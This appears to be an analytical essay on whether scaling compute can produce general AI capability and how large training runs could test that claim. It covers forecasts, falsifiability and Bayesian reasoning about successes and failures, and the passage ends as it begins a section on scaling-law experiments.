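# Testing the scaling hypothesis: what very large compute investments can and cannot show about general capability

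## What the scaling hypothesis claims

The scaling hypothesis is the idea that current machine-learning methods will produce general capability if developers give them enough computing power and data. General capability means competence at about the human level or above across most intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Many writers call a system with that competence artificial general intelligence (AGI). The hypothesis took its present form around 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a text-generating model that cost a few million dollars in computing to train. Five years later, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). They read the spending as an implicit forecast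 of very capable AI, though they add that fear of falling behind a rival could explain part of it.

### The vocabulary

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections. Its parameters are the numbers that set the strength of each connection, and training repeatedly adjusts them so that the network's outputs fit its training data better. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2 had a year earlier. Both are language models, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines as machine-learning systems optimised to predict the next word in a sequence. Nearly all language models now use the same neural network design, the Transformer, introduced in 2017.

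Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication, and describe its growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is at most about 300 times as much as GPT-3.

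Training comes in stages. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a simplified account in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026): a developer builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model on a very large body of data, and then applies other techniques to bring out what the model can do. During pretraining the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure nudges the parameters so that the token which really came next becomes more likely. The model's loss is its average error on text it did not train on:

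loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

where N is the number of tokens in the test text. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, that token adds one bit to the sum; at one eighth it adds three bits, and a confident correct guess adds almost nothing. Log-perplexity is another name for the same quantity.

Post-training is everything a developer does to the model after pretraining. Much of it is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Scale AI, which helps Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple train models, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that RL was part of more than half of its training work, up from probably less than a quarter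 six months before. Pretraining loss does not capture the effects of post-training, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

Developers can also use more compute when a model answers a question, without changing its parameters. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before giving a final answer, or generate many candidate answers and search among them.

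### From the bitter lesson to GPT-3

The older argument for the hypothesis comes from the history of AI. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews seventy years of research and concludes that general methods that can use more computation end up far ahead of methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Twenty years later the same thing happened in Go, where search was combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that drew on expert knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, a method that can use more of it overtakes one that cannot.

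None of this implies that language models, or any other existing method, will be enough. Sutton himself is sceptical of language models. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel paraphrases the objection, roughly, as being that a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and purpose-built practice environments to learn how to use Excel. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues observe that giving brute-force search more compute fails in nearly every domain of any difficulty, including chess, and that the breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently. On that reading, Sutton's cases favour methods that use compute well, and people had to find those methods first.

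Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote down a related idea in 2017 as the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Amodei told Patel that it listed seven things that matter: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two related to numerical stability. Under the hypothesis, cleverness beyond these matters little. Even this early version depended on more than compute, so a huge training run on narrow data would not have been a fair test of it.

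GPT-3 prompted the fullest statement of the hypothesis, Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Gwern had expected the returns to size to be fading by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3's loss was still on the trend line set by much smaller models. The model could also learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do. Gwern's "strong scaling hypothesis" holds that once researchers have a scalable architecture that they can apply fairly uniformly, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. A "weak" version, which Gwern ascribes to DeepMind, holds that researchers must still invent the right algorithms for each module, although each module scales once it exists.

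The case for the strong version rests on what Gwern called the pretraining thesis, an argument about what it takes to predict text very well. Gwern illustrates it with rough figures in bits per character. A random guesser needs 8 bits. A model that has learned the frequencies of letters and spaces needs about 5, and one that has learned words and punctuation needs 3 or 4. Associations between words (a passage that mentions Jefferson may soon mention Washington) bring it under 3, and at about 2 the sentences start to make sense. After that, the remaining errors are rare, so fixing them improves the average very little. Always choosing the right pronoun for a character named Janelle, where a weaker model guesses between "he" and "she", lowers the average by less than 0.02 bits. Remembering ten sentences later that a character has died lowers it by far less. People need about 0.7 bits. According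 to the argument, a model can close the last part of the gap only by capturing whatever produced the text, such as physical causes, people's intentions or the rules of arithmetic. Memorising fails because there are too many cases; past a certain number of sums, a procedure for addition takes less room than a table of answers.

Gwern had long found this argument impossible to refute but unconvincing. It shows that a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but leaves open whether any real training run would reach that loss. The necessary text might not exist, the network might keep learning only facts and surface patterns, or the architecture might saturate. GPT-3 persuaded Gwern that the trend was real, but by an extrapolation that Gwern called irresponsible, matching human prediction would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. This is roughly 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, several thousand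 times the compute ceiling for most of the 2026 Claude models, though better algorithms now get more out of each operation.

### Three claims under one name

Current papers attach the phrase "scaling hypothesis" to quite different statements. In *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) it means that larger models trained on more data perform predictably better across a widening range of tasks. In *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) it means that more size, data and compute, perhaps with some refinement of the architecture, will yield systems approaching general intelligence. Underneath both lies a narrower statement about prediction error alone. The three need separate names:

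- **Loss claim:** loss keeps falling predictably as compute grows.
- **Task claim:** as loss falls, models get better at tasks people care about.
- **Sufficiency claim:** scaling present methods, without a basic new idea, reaches general capability.

The loss claim could hold while the task claim fails. A model might keep lowering its loss by learning more names, dates and stock phrases, and never master the rare inferences that each lower it by only a ten-thousandth of a bit. OpenAI concedes that perplexity does not directly correspond to any task people care about, but its own models give the task claim some support. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make productive use of written-out reasoning, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Post-training improved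 over the same years, so lower loss does not account for all of these gains. Pachocki says that nobody knew beforehand which ability would appear at which loss, and Gwern said much the same of GPT-3 in 2020. Someone who accepts the task claim can therefore expect models to improve without knowing which abilities will.

The task claim could hold while the sufficiency claim fails. Models might get better at everything their training data covers but stay poor at everything else, or the gains might shrink until general capability lay beyond any affordable training run. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds a view of this kind. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarises him as saying that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do. *What General Intelligence Requires* raises a more philosophical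 objection. It argues that general intelligence is constrained at several levels of description, none reducible to another, and that computational architecture accounts for only part of what is needed. The argument relies on the idea that many different lower-level arrangements can realise the same higher-level kind. That idea could also count against the objection, since a trained network might be one of those arrangements.

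The sufficiency claim depends heavily on what counts as a "basic new idea". Sarma and colleagues describe believers in sufficiency as allowing for tool use, document retrieval, written-out reasoning and incremental changes to the architecture. Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that the current recipe will not reach human-level AGI, and name some missing ingredients: near-unlimited context, learning that continues after training, and robust decision-making in interactive settings. But they class these as evolutions of the present paradigm. Their list therefore contradicts the sufficiency claim only if at least one of the ingredients, such as continual learning, is instead counted as a basic new idea.

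### What now counts as scaling

In 2020 "scaling" meant larger pretraining runs. Genewein and colleagues write that by mid-2026 the later stages of training had started to match and overtake general pretraining in compute. Patel asked Amodei what the scaling hypothesis now was, since pretraining had well-known public trends over many orders of magnitude but reinforcement learning (RL) had no publicly known scaling law. Amodei replied that the hypothesis had not changed since 2017. He said that RL is one more objective that scales, that scores on mathematics contests rise with the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic sees the same pattern on a wide variety of other RL tasks.

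Figures that Kaplan published in December 2026 show how much the choice of meaning matters. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, reports them for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. The models o1 and o3 are reasoning models, trained with RL to work through a problem at length before answering.

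| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If scaling means only pretraining, the relevant comparison is between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which has a lower loss and scores ten points higher, roughly as the task claim predicts. If it also includes RL and answer-time compute, the comparison is between GPT-4o and o3, which scores 22 points higher at almost the same loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's loss figures that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, before pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Those years hardly tested the scaling hypothesis in the narrow sense, but they were a run of successes for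 it in the broad sense. The broad sense also makes the hypothesis's claims less dependent on each other, because RL and answer-time compute might produce general capability even if pretraining loss stopped falling.

### The main positions

Sarma and colleagues group experts by their views. "Scaling maximalists", such as Amodei, think that larger versions of today's architectures and the help of AI in research could produce AGI within a few years, by the early 2030s at the latest on the faster forecasts. They consider algorithmic improvements minor compared with added compute. "Paradigm shift advocates" accept deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, as a foundation but think it needs significant work beyond scaling. Some expect targeted innovations to be enough, and Sutskever, who thinks the field has returned to an "age of research" with bigger computers, fits best in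 this group. Others see more fundamental limits. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models lack world models (internal representations of how the world works), grounding in the senses and the capacity to plan. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," LeCun said before leaving Meta, as Transformer reported in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026). The RAND grouping also includes "economic skeptics", but they doubt how fast AI will change the economy and can hold any view about scaling. Sarma and colleagues note that both maximalists and paradigm shift advocates expect benchmark scores to keep rising but disagree about whether the gains will extend to genuinely novel tasks.

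## The logic of the test: what success and failure would each show

People who hold the sufficiency claim may specify how much scale is enough, or claim only that some amount is. If they leave the amount open, one system that reached general capability through scaling would prove the claim true, but no failed run could prove it false, because one can always conceive of a larger run that might have succeeded. The same is true of any claim that something exists somewhere. A single microbe on another planet would prove that there is life beyond Earth, but no number of barren planets would prove that there is none.

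The claim that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP suffices for general capability is testable. Someone can carry out that run, and if the resulting model is not general, either the claim is wrong or something went wrong with the run. Failure would also count against every smaller figure, assuming that extra compute does no harm, but not against a larger one such as 10²⁸ FLOP.

According to *Tour II Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2018), a chapter of Deborah Mayo's book on severe testing, the philosopher Karl Popper separated science from pseudoscience by asking whether its theories were testable and falsifiable. Only the claim with a number meets that standard. The open-ended claim still has some content, because a success could confirm it and failures can make it less probable. How much less probable depends on where its supporters thought the threshold lay before the runs began.

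### Attempts to name the required scale

Gwern's estimate that matching human prediction of text would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute rests on one formula, which OpenAI's researchers had fitted to the GPT-3 family of models:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. Gwern guessed that people's loss is about half that, 0.86. The formula gives a loss of 0.86 at roughly 8 billion petaflop/s-days, 2.2 million times GPT-3's total. In 2020 such a run would have cost about $10 trillion. Gwern expected the cost to fall to around $1 billion by 2038 if hardware and algorithms kept improving at their recent pace.

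The weakest part of the estimate is the guess at how well people predict text. Gwern found no human score for the kind of web text behind the curve and relied on patchy comparisons from other benchmarks, including an unsourced OpenAI figure. Because the exponent is so small, the compute estimate varies with roughly the 21st power of the ratio between GPT-3's error and a person's. With a ratio of 1.5 instead of 2, the formula gives a little under 5,000 times GPT-3's compute, and with 2.5 it gives about 200 million times. Human-level prediction may also be the wrong target, since OpenAI's models already produce groundbreaking mathematics even though nobody has trained a model at anything near the estimated scale.

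Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used a different method, which produced a probability distribution. Cotra studied transformative AI (TAI), roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which is related to general capability but not identical to it. She made several guesses about how much training compute such a system would need given the algorithms of 2020, tied most of them to a biological quantity, and weighted them by plausibility. The research organisation Epoch AI describes the method as treating compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress.

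| Anchor | What the estimate rests on | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Computation in one brain as a person grows up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network that does about ten times as much computation per second as a brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As above, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
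| Neural network, long horizon | As above, with feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in the nervous systems of all our animal ancestors | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than the evolution anchor | 10% |

The neural network anchors start from a model that uses about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The training data it needs grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters. The "horizon" is how long the model must act before its actions can be evaluated for training. If feedback takes a year instead of a second, each training example takes about 30 million times as much compute, which is roughly why Cotra's median estimates run from 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons to 10³⁸ for long ones. Sarma and colleagues object that forecasts of this kind rest on an undemonstrated link between brain-equivalent compute and AGI, and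 that modest changes to the biological estimates can move the forecast by decades.

Cotra also applied a rough test to the distribution. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, had taken about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if that much compute or slightly more were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it, or at least something with massive economic impact. Cotra set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ FLOP to about zero and reduced the probability of larger requirements by an amount that shrank to nothing at 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the probability in the human lifetime estimate and 10% in the short-horizon one, but less than 5% in each of the others. The absence of success was evidence against anchors that favored cheap runs, but almost none against the evolution anchor, which was almost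 twenty orders of magnitude beyond what anyone could then afford.

Six years later, the distribution has held up better than the date derived from it. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close but that Cotra badly underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while the later estimate is 200%, which means efficiency triples annually. At that rate, a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. A claim that a given number of operations is enough must therefore also specify which year's algorithms it assumes.

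The retrospective also describes the short-horizon anchor as "ruled out", because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being AGI. That conclusion is premature, because Cotra's horizon is the delay before feedback during training, not the length of the tasks a finished model can do, and the median for that anchor is still more than a hundred times larger than 7 × 10²⁸.

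### What a failed run would refute

If a developer carries out a 10²⁷ FLOP run and the model falls well short of general capability, the failure will be hard to interpret, for a reason that the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Duhem held that a hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with other assumptions about the world and the measuring instruments. A failed prediction therefore shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. Duhem's example was Léon Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. The theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and Foucault found the reverse. Duhem replied that the prediction had come from Newton's whole system of optics, and that physicists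 could probably have built another particle-based system that fitted the result.

The prediction that a large run will produce a general model also depends on auxiliary assumptions, which must be true for the result to bear on the hypothesis.

| Assumption | How it could be false | A separate check |
|---|---|---|
| Enough good data | The text is repetitive, narrow or simply too scarce | Keep compute fixed, vary the data, and compare the losses |
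| A sound recipe | The model has too many parameters for its data, or badly chosen settings | Train a series of small models the same way and see whether the large one lands on their curve |
| No bugs | A software or hardware fault damages training | Inspect the logs, then repeat part of the run from a saved copy |
| Adequate post-training and elicitation | The model has abilities that nobody has brought out | Give other teams time to improve the prompts, tools and further training, and see whether scores still rise |
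| A valid test | The questions measure something else, or their answers are wrong | Try the test on capable people and on systems known to be narrow |
| Enough scale | The threshold lies further up | Carry out a larger run |

*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) describes how engineers choose designs using small models and datasets because they expect the results to carry over to large ones, and how they use fitted formulas to divide a budget between parameters and data. A large run that misses the curve fitted to smaller runs therefore suggests a fault in the data, the recipe or the code. A shortage of data is harder to dismiss as a fault. Sarma and colleagues cite estimates that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. If the necessary data do not exist, a supporter of the scaling hypothesis who blames a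 failure on the data is close to conceding that present methods are not enough.

Gwern points out that a model's output can show that it knows something, but not that it doesn't. Poor prompts lowered GPT-3's early scores, and so did the way its input split up words and numbers, which hurt arithmetic in particular. Anyone who took those scores as the model's limit would have underestimated it. More effort could always reveal more ability, but an evaluator can at least record how much effort went into eliciting it and whether the last round still improved the results.

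The last row of the table differs from the rest because investigators can check it only by testing the hypothesis again. Even if they have ruled out problems with the data, the recipe, the code, the elicitation and the benchmark, they cannot tell from a failed run whether the threshold is higher or does not exist.

Scientists who blame an auxiliary assumption are sometimes right. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, closer to the Sun. But Vulcan did not exist, and the discrepancy remained unexplained until Einstein's general relativity.

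Gwern cites an example from AI, taken from an interview with the computer scientist Peter Norvig. Around 1981, Norvig and some fellow graduate students built a neural network from scratch. It learned a toy problem, but on its first real problem it ran overnight and for another day without converging on a solution. They gave up and returned to systems based on hand-coded knowledge. Gwern estimates that the whole attempt used as much computation as a 2020 graphics chip performs in 0.8 milliseconds. The attempt very probably failed for lack of scale, but nobody could have shown that at the time, and people tell such stories mainly about methods that later worked.

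The appeal to an eighth planet was respectable because it predicted where to point a telescope. Explanations for a disappointing training run can also make testable predictions. If poor data were to blame, then training on better data with the same compute should lower the loss. If elicitation was at fault, a second team should be able to raise the scores without retraining the model from scratch. An explanation that makes no further predictions protects the hypothesis but can't itself be tested, so it deserves little weight.

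### How far a failure should move belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. For a hypothesis H and a result R:

P(H given R) = P(R if H) × P(H) / [P(R if H) × P(H) + P(R if not H) × P(not H)]

How much a result R should change our belief in a hypothesis H depends on the likelihood ratio, P(R if H) divided by P(R if not H). This is how many times more probable the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A result with a ratio near 1 should barely change our belief.

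Let H be the claim that some scale within the next ten orders of magnitude suffices, and suppose that someone gives it a 50% chance. This person has no idea where the threshold is, and so puts a tenth of the probability on each order of magnitude. A developer then carries out a run ten times larger than any before, and it fails. If H is true, the chance of that failure was 90%, because the threshold had a 90% chance of lying further up. If H is false, failure was certain. The new belief is

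0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.95 ≈ 47%.

The largest training run in history has failed, and belief has dropped by less than three percentage points.

The same failed run would lower confidence more for someone who also began with a 50% belief in H but expected success sooner. Suppose this person places half of the probability under H on the next order of magnitude. Failure then had a 50% chance if H is true, so their belief in H falls to 0.25 / 0.75, or 33%.

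Suppose, with the even spread, that there is also a 30% chance that the run has a flaw that would make it fail at any scale. A run at the right scale then succeeds only if it is also sound, so under H the chance of success is 0.1 × 0.7, or 7%, and the chance of failure is 93%. After a failure, belief in H is 0.93 / 1.93, or about 48%. The same doubt about the run means that the bolder believer's confidence falls only to 39%, instead of 33%. Checking the auxiliary assumptions one by one is useful because if investigators later show that the run was sound, the failure regains its full effect on belief.

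Repeated failures follow a pattern that Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, worked out for a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and each drawer is equally likely to hold it. After seven empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk at all has fallen to 33%. Yet the chance of finding it in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 33%, because only one is left. If the starting belief is L and there are n equally likely places, then after i failures:

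chance that it is there at all = (n − i) × L / (n − i × L)

chance that the next search succeeds = L / (n − i × L)

With ten orders of magnitude in place of the drawers and a starting belief of 50%, a series of sound runs, each ten times larger than the last, would give these figures:

| Failed runs so far | Belief that some scale in the range suffices | Chance that the next run succeeds |
|---|---|---|
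| 0 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 47% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 41% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 33% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 9% | 9.1% |

Each failure can therefore make someone less confident in scaling overall and, without contradiction, more hopeful about the next run. After three failures, at a thousand times today's scale, belief is still at 41%. The later rows illustrate the arithmetic rather than realistic budgets, since nine further orders of magnitude would mean a billion times the compute. If the person spreads the probability over a hundred orders of magnitude instead of ten, the first failure lowers belief only from 50% to 49.7%. At the extreme, Falk and colleagues note, a searcher who starts out certain that the object is there stays certain until the last place turns out to be empty.

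Training runs rarely pass or fail the test outright. They usually produce a model that is better than the last one but still not general, and this result supports scaling only if the scaling hypothesis made it more likely than the rival view did. Scaling maximalists and paradigm shift advocates both expect benchmark scores to keep rising. If each side gave such a rise a 95% chance, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the rise would give nobody a reason to change their mind, however large it was. A gain that sceptics had called unlikely would raise belief in scaling even if the model fell short of generality.

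### What a success would show

A single success would show that some amount of scale is enough, but that proof is only as strong as the judgement that the model is general and that scaling made it so. Philosophers distinguish the difficulty of making that judgement from Duhem's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "contrastive" underdetermination, in which the evidence that supports one theory supports a rival equally well.

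Take the even spread over ten orders of magnitude again, with a 50% prior and a sound run, but suppose this time that the model passes whatever test the evaluators chose. If only a general system could pass, belief in H goes to 100%. Suppose instead that a system without general capability has a 5% chance of passing, perhaps because it met similar questions in training. If H is false, a pass has a probability of 5%. If H is true, the run has a 10% chance of reaching the threshold and passing on merit, and in the other 90% of cases it still has a 5% chance of passing anyway. This adds up to 14.5%, and belief rises to

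0.145 / (0.145 + 0.05) ≈ 74%.

When the chance of an undeserved pass is 20%, belief reaches only 58%. Belief rises above 90% only if that chance is 1% or less. The person who had expected success at this scale again moves further, from 50% to 91% with the 5% error rate, because that person had predicted the pass.

Suppose next that the run changed the method as well as adding compute, and that there is a 5% chance that this change was a basic new idea that would have produced a general system even if scaling present methods never could. There are now two ways to pass when H is false, with a combined probability of nearly 10%. A pass is therefore weaker evidence for the sufficiency claim, and the probability of H after a pass is 66% rather than 74%. The developer may have built general capability in either case, which for most practical purposes would matter far more than the cause.

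The size of this loss depends partly on how scaling is defined. Under a broad definition that includes reinforcement learning and answer-time compute, fewer changes count as basic new ideas. If a supporter widens the definition after seeing which change worked, success is certain to count in favour of the hypothesis, so it loses most of its value as evidence.

### Whether the hypothesis is falsifiable

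Rushing and Gomez-Lavin take the complaint about missing numbers further than Gwern or Cotra did. They divide the scaling hypothesis into a weak and a strong version, though they use these terms differently from Gwern. In their weak version, a model's error on held-out data falls as a power law of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by the same factor. This is a precise form of the loss claim. In their strong version, new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls. This is a form of the task claim with two added conditions, that the abilities appear sharply and that nobody can easily predict when.

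They regard the weak version as easy to falsify, since it would be false if the loss stopped falling as compute grew. But they also call it uninteresting, because researchers care about the loss only for its supposed connection with ability. Without that connection, a break in the curve would matter little.

The strong version matters more, and some critics argue that no result could disprove it. A supporter who does not say which abilities will appear, or when, can count any new ability as a success and any absence as a sign that the model is still too small. Critics around 2020 made the same complaint. Gwern, who defended the hypothesis, noted in December 2020 that almost no researcher would say publicly what models with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters would be able to do.

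Their remaining objections concern measurement. They cite evidence that a scoring rule can make ability appear to jump suddenly, which controlled experiments on tasks can investigate. They also doubt that tests designed for people measure the same thing in machines. Psychologists trust intelligence tests partly because people who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on others, which suggests a common underlying ability. Commentators had credited GPT-4 with an IQ of 150, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite an analysis in which language models' answers lacked the correlations found in people's, and they conclude that such scores are effectively meaningless. Apes evolved while cooperating and competing with each other, so there is reason to think that tests of whether an ape understands other minds measure a real ability. There is no comparable account of what a language model's abilities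 are for.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's argument is persuasive about the strong version as they define it, but it depends heavily on that definition. Unpredictability describes what forecasters know, and a supporter can drop it and still hold that lower loss brings new abilities. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask for predictions of exact abilities before a model is scaled up. A forecast that names a task, a score, an amount of compute and a date can turn out wrong, and it fixes the defect they identify. Gwern's essay contains a modest example, an estimate made by eye from the published curves that models would beat many benchmarks, including the common-sense reasoning test WinoGrande, by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters.

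A forecaster can make a testable prediction without knowing which ability will come next. Suppose evaluators collect 200 varied tasks that the current best model fails, and a supporter predicts that a model trained with ten times the compute will pass at least 60 of them. The prediction is wrong if the model passes fewer than 60, even though the supporter never said which ones it would pass. Such a prediction allows for the uncertainty about individual abilities that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider fatal.

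Sceptics of scaling can also state what evidence would weaken their view. *What General Intelligence Requires* argues that scaling alone cannot produce general intelligence. It ties this thesis to five predictions, each with a named family of benchmarks and a condition that would count against it.

Such forecasts are only a partial repair. If one fails, the forecaster can blame an auxiliary assumption or say that the threshold was a little higher, and the general thesis survives in weakened form. A single miss does little harm to a supporter's credibility, but repeated misses, each followed by a revised date, erode it much as the table of failed runs describes. Forecasts also don't settle whether the chosen tasks measure general capability, because a prediction about 200 tasks is falsifiable even if the tasks are a poor sample of what people can do.

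Their verdict on the weak version is also too harsh. By their own account, the curves are uninteresting only if lower loss has no connection with ability, so anyone who finds the connection plausible should care a good deal if the curves flatten. Their falsifiable version has a different problem, which comes from its precision. They put the power-law exponent between about −0.1 and −0.35, but the curve behind Gwern's calculation has an exponent of −0.048, so their version, taken literally, was false four years before they published it. No one would treat that as a defeat for scaling, since the loss did keep falling along a power law. Anyone designing a sensible test would have to specify beforehand which departures from the curve matter.

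### RAND's proposed test

Sarma and colleagues, in their RAND review of AGI forecasting, come closest to describing an experiment. They write that the most informative evidence will come from watching how capabilities develop in training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Continued improvement in loss would not settle the matter, and neither would higher scores on familiar benchmarks. They want to know whether the gains extend to genuinely new tasks and domains, and they name three things to measure:

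- reasoning on problems unlike those in the training data
- tasks that require inference about causes
- problems with many steps that unfold over a long time.

Robust performance on all of these would considerably strengthen the case that scaling suffices. If performance levelled off or stayed brittle despite a huge increase in compute, it would strengthen the case that the architecture is missing an ingredient. Evaluators would also need methods to tell real generalisation from sophisticated interpolation, in which the model fills in gaps between examples it has already seen. Designing such methods is a significant unsolved problem.

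The proposal improves on a bare appeal to scale because it names outcomes on which the two camps' predictions differ. But it doesn't define what would count as "robust" or "brittle", so a supporter and a sceptic could look at the same results and disagree about which word applies. Money is also a poor measure of the experiment's size, since $10 billion buys more computation every year, and a developer might spend most of it on reinforcement learning instead of pretraining. The arithmetic above also suggests that a negative result would change belief only modestly. Even if a $10 billion run were a thousand times larger than its predecessors, its failure, assuming the run was sound, would lower the belief of the person with the even spread only to 41%, the same as three separate tenfold failures would. If there were also a 30% chance that the run was flawed, belief would fall only to 44%.

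Elsewhere in the review, Sarma and colleagues give more specific examples. They say planners should revise the assumptions behind long timelines if AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. A fair test also needs results that would count against short timelines.

### What makes a test severe

According to Mayo, passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. A rise in benchmark scores that everyone expected does not meet this condition. A large training run could come much closer to meeting it if its organisers settled certain matters beforehand.

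The test would require predictions fixed in advance, with the tasks, scoring rules and pass marks in writing. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that AI researchers borrow preregistration from the social sciences, where researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect data. They also recommend using several metrics, so that no single scoring rule can create or hide a jump. Supporters and sceptics should write down a probability for each outcome. Their likelihood ratios would then be on record, and neither side could say afterwards that it had expected the result all along.

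The organisers would also need to state a budget that gives the compute for pretraining, for reinforcement learning and for answering each question. It should say when the algorithms were developed, because a threefold yearly gain in efficiency soon changes how capable a model a given amount of compute can produce. It should also cover elicitation, so that readers know how much effort was made before a failure was declared. Part of the money should go to a control run that uses the old recipe at the new scale. If only the new recipe passes, more compute alone did not cause the success.

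A stopping rule matters for successes as well as failures. Suppose a system without general capability has a 5% chance of passing on any one attempt, and the developer keeps adjusting the prompts and trying fresh versions of the test until the model passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one undeserved pass in twenty attempts is 64%. With the even spread over ten orders of magnitude, a pass obtained this way would raise a 50% belief to only 51%.

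For failures, the rule has to limit how much further scaling supporters can ask for before they give up the claim. A supporter who thinks the threshold, if there is one, is equally likely to lie in each of the next three orders of magnitude of compute, and who agrees to stop there, makes a much riskier claim than one who allows ten. If the first supporter starts out 50% confident in the claim, a failure in a sound test after one order of magnitude lowers that confidence to 40%, a second failure after two lowers it to 25%, and a third after three lowers it to zero.

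## Controlled experiments on prediction error

The loss claim is the easiest of the three to test, because researchers can measure loss precisely without first agreeing on what intelligence is. They can also run experiments in which they train many models that differ only in size, data or compute.

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models for *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, on compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to train on less text. At each budget the team varied the model's size and measured the loss. Small models had too few parameters and large ones had too little training, so the best size lay in between. The team then fitted a curve, called a scaling law, through the lowest loss at each budget. Extending the curve to a larger budget gives a forecast of the loss there.

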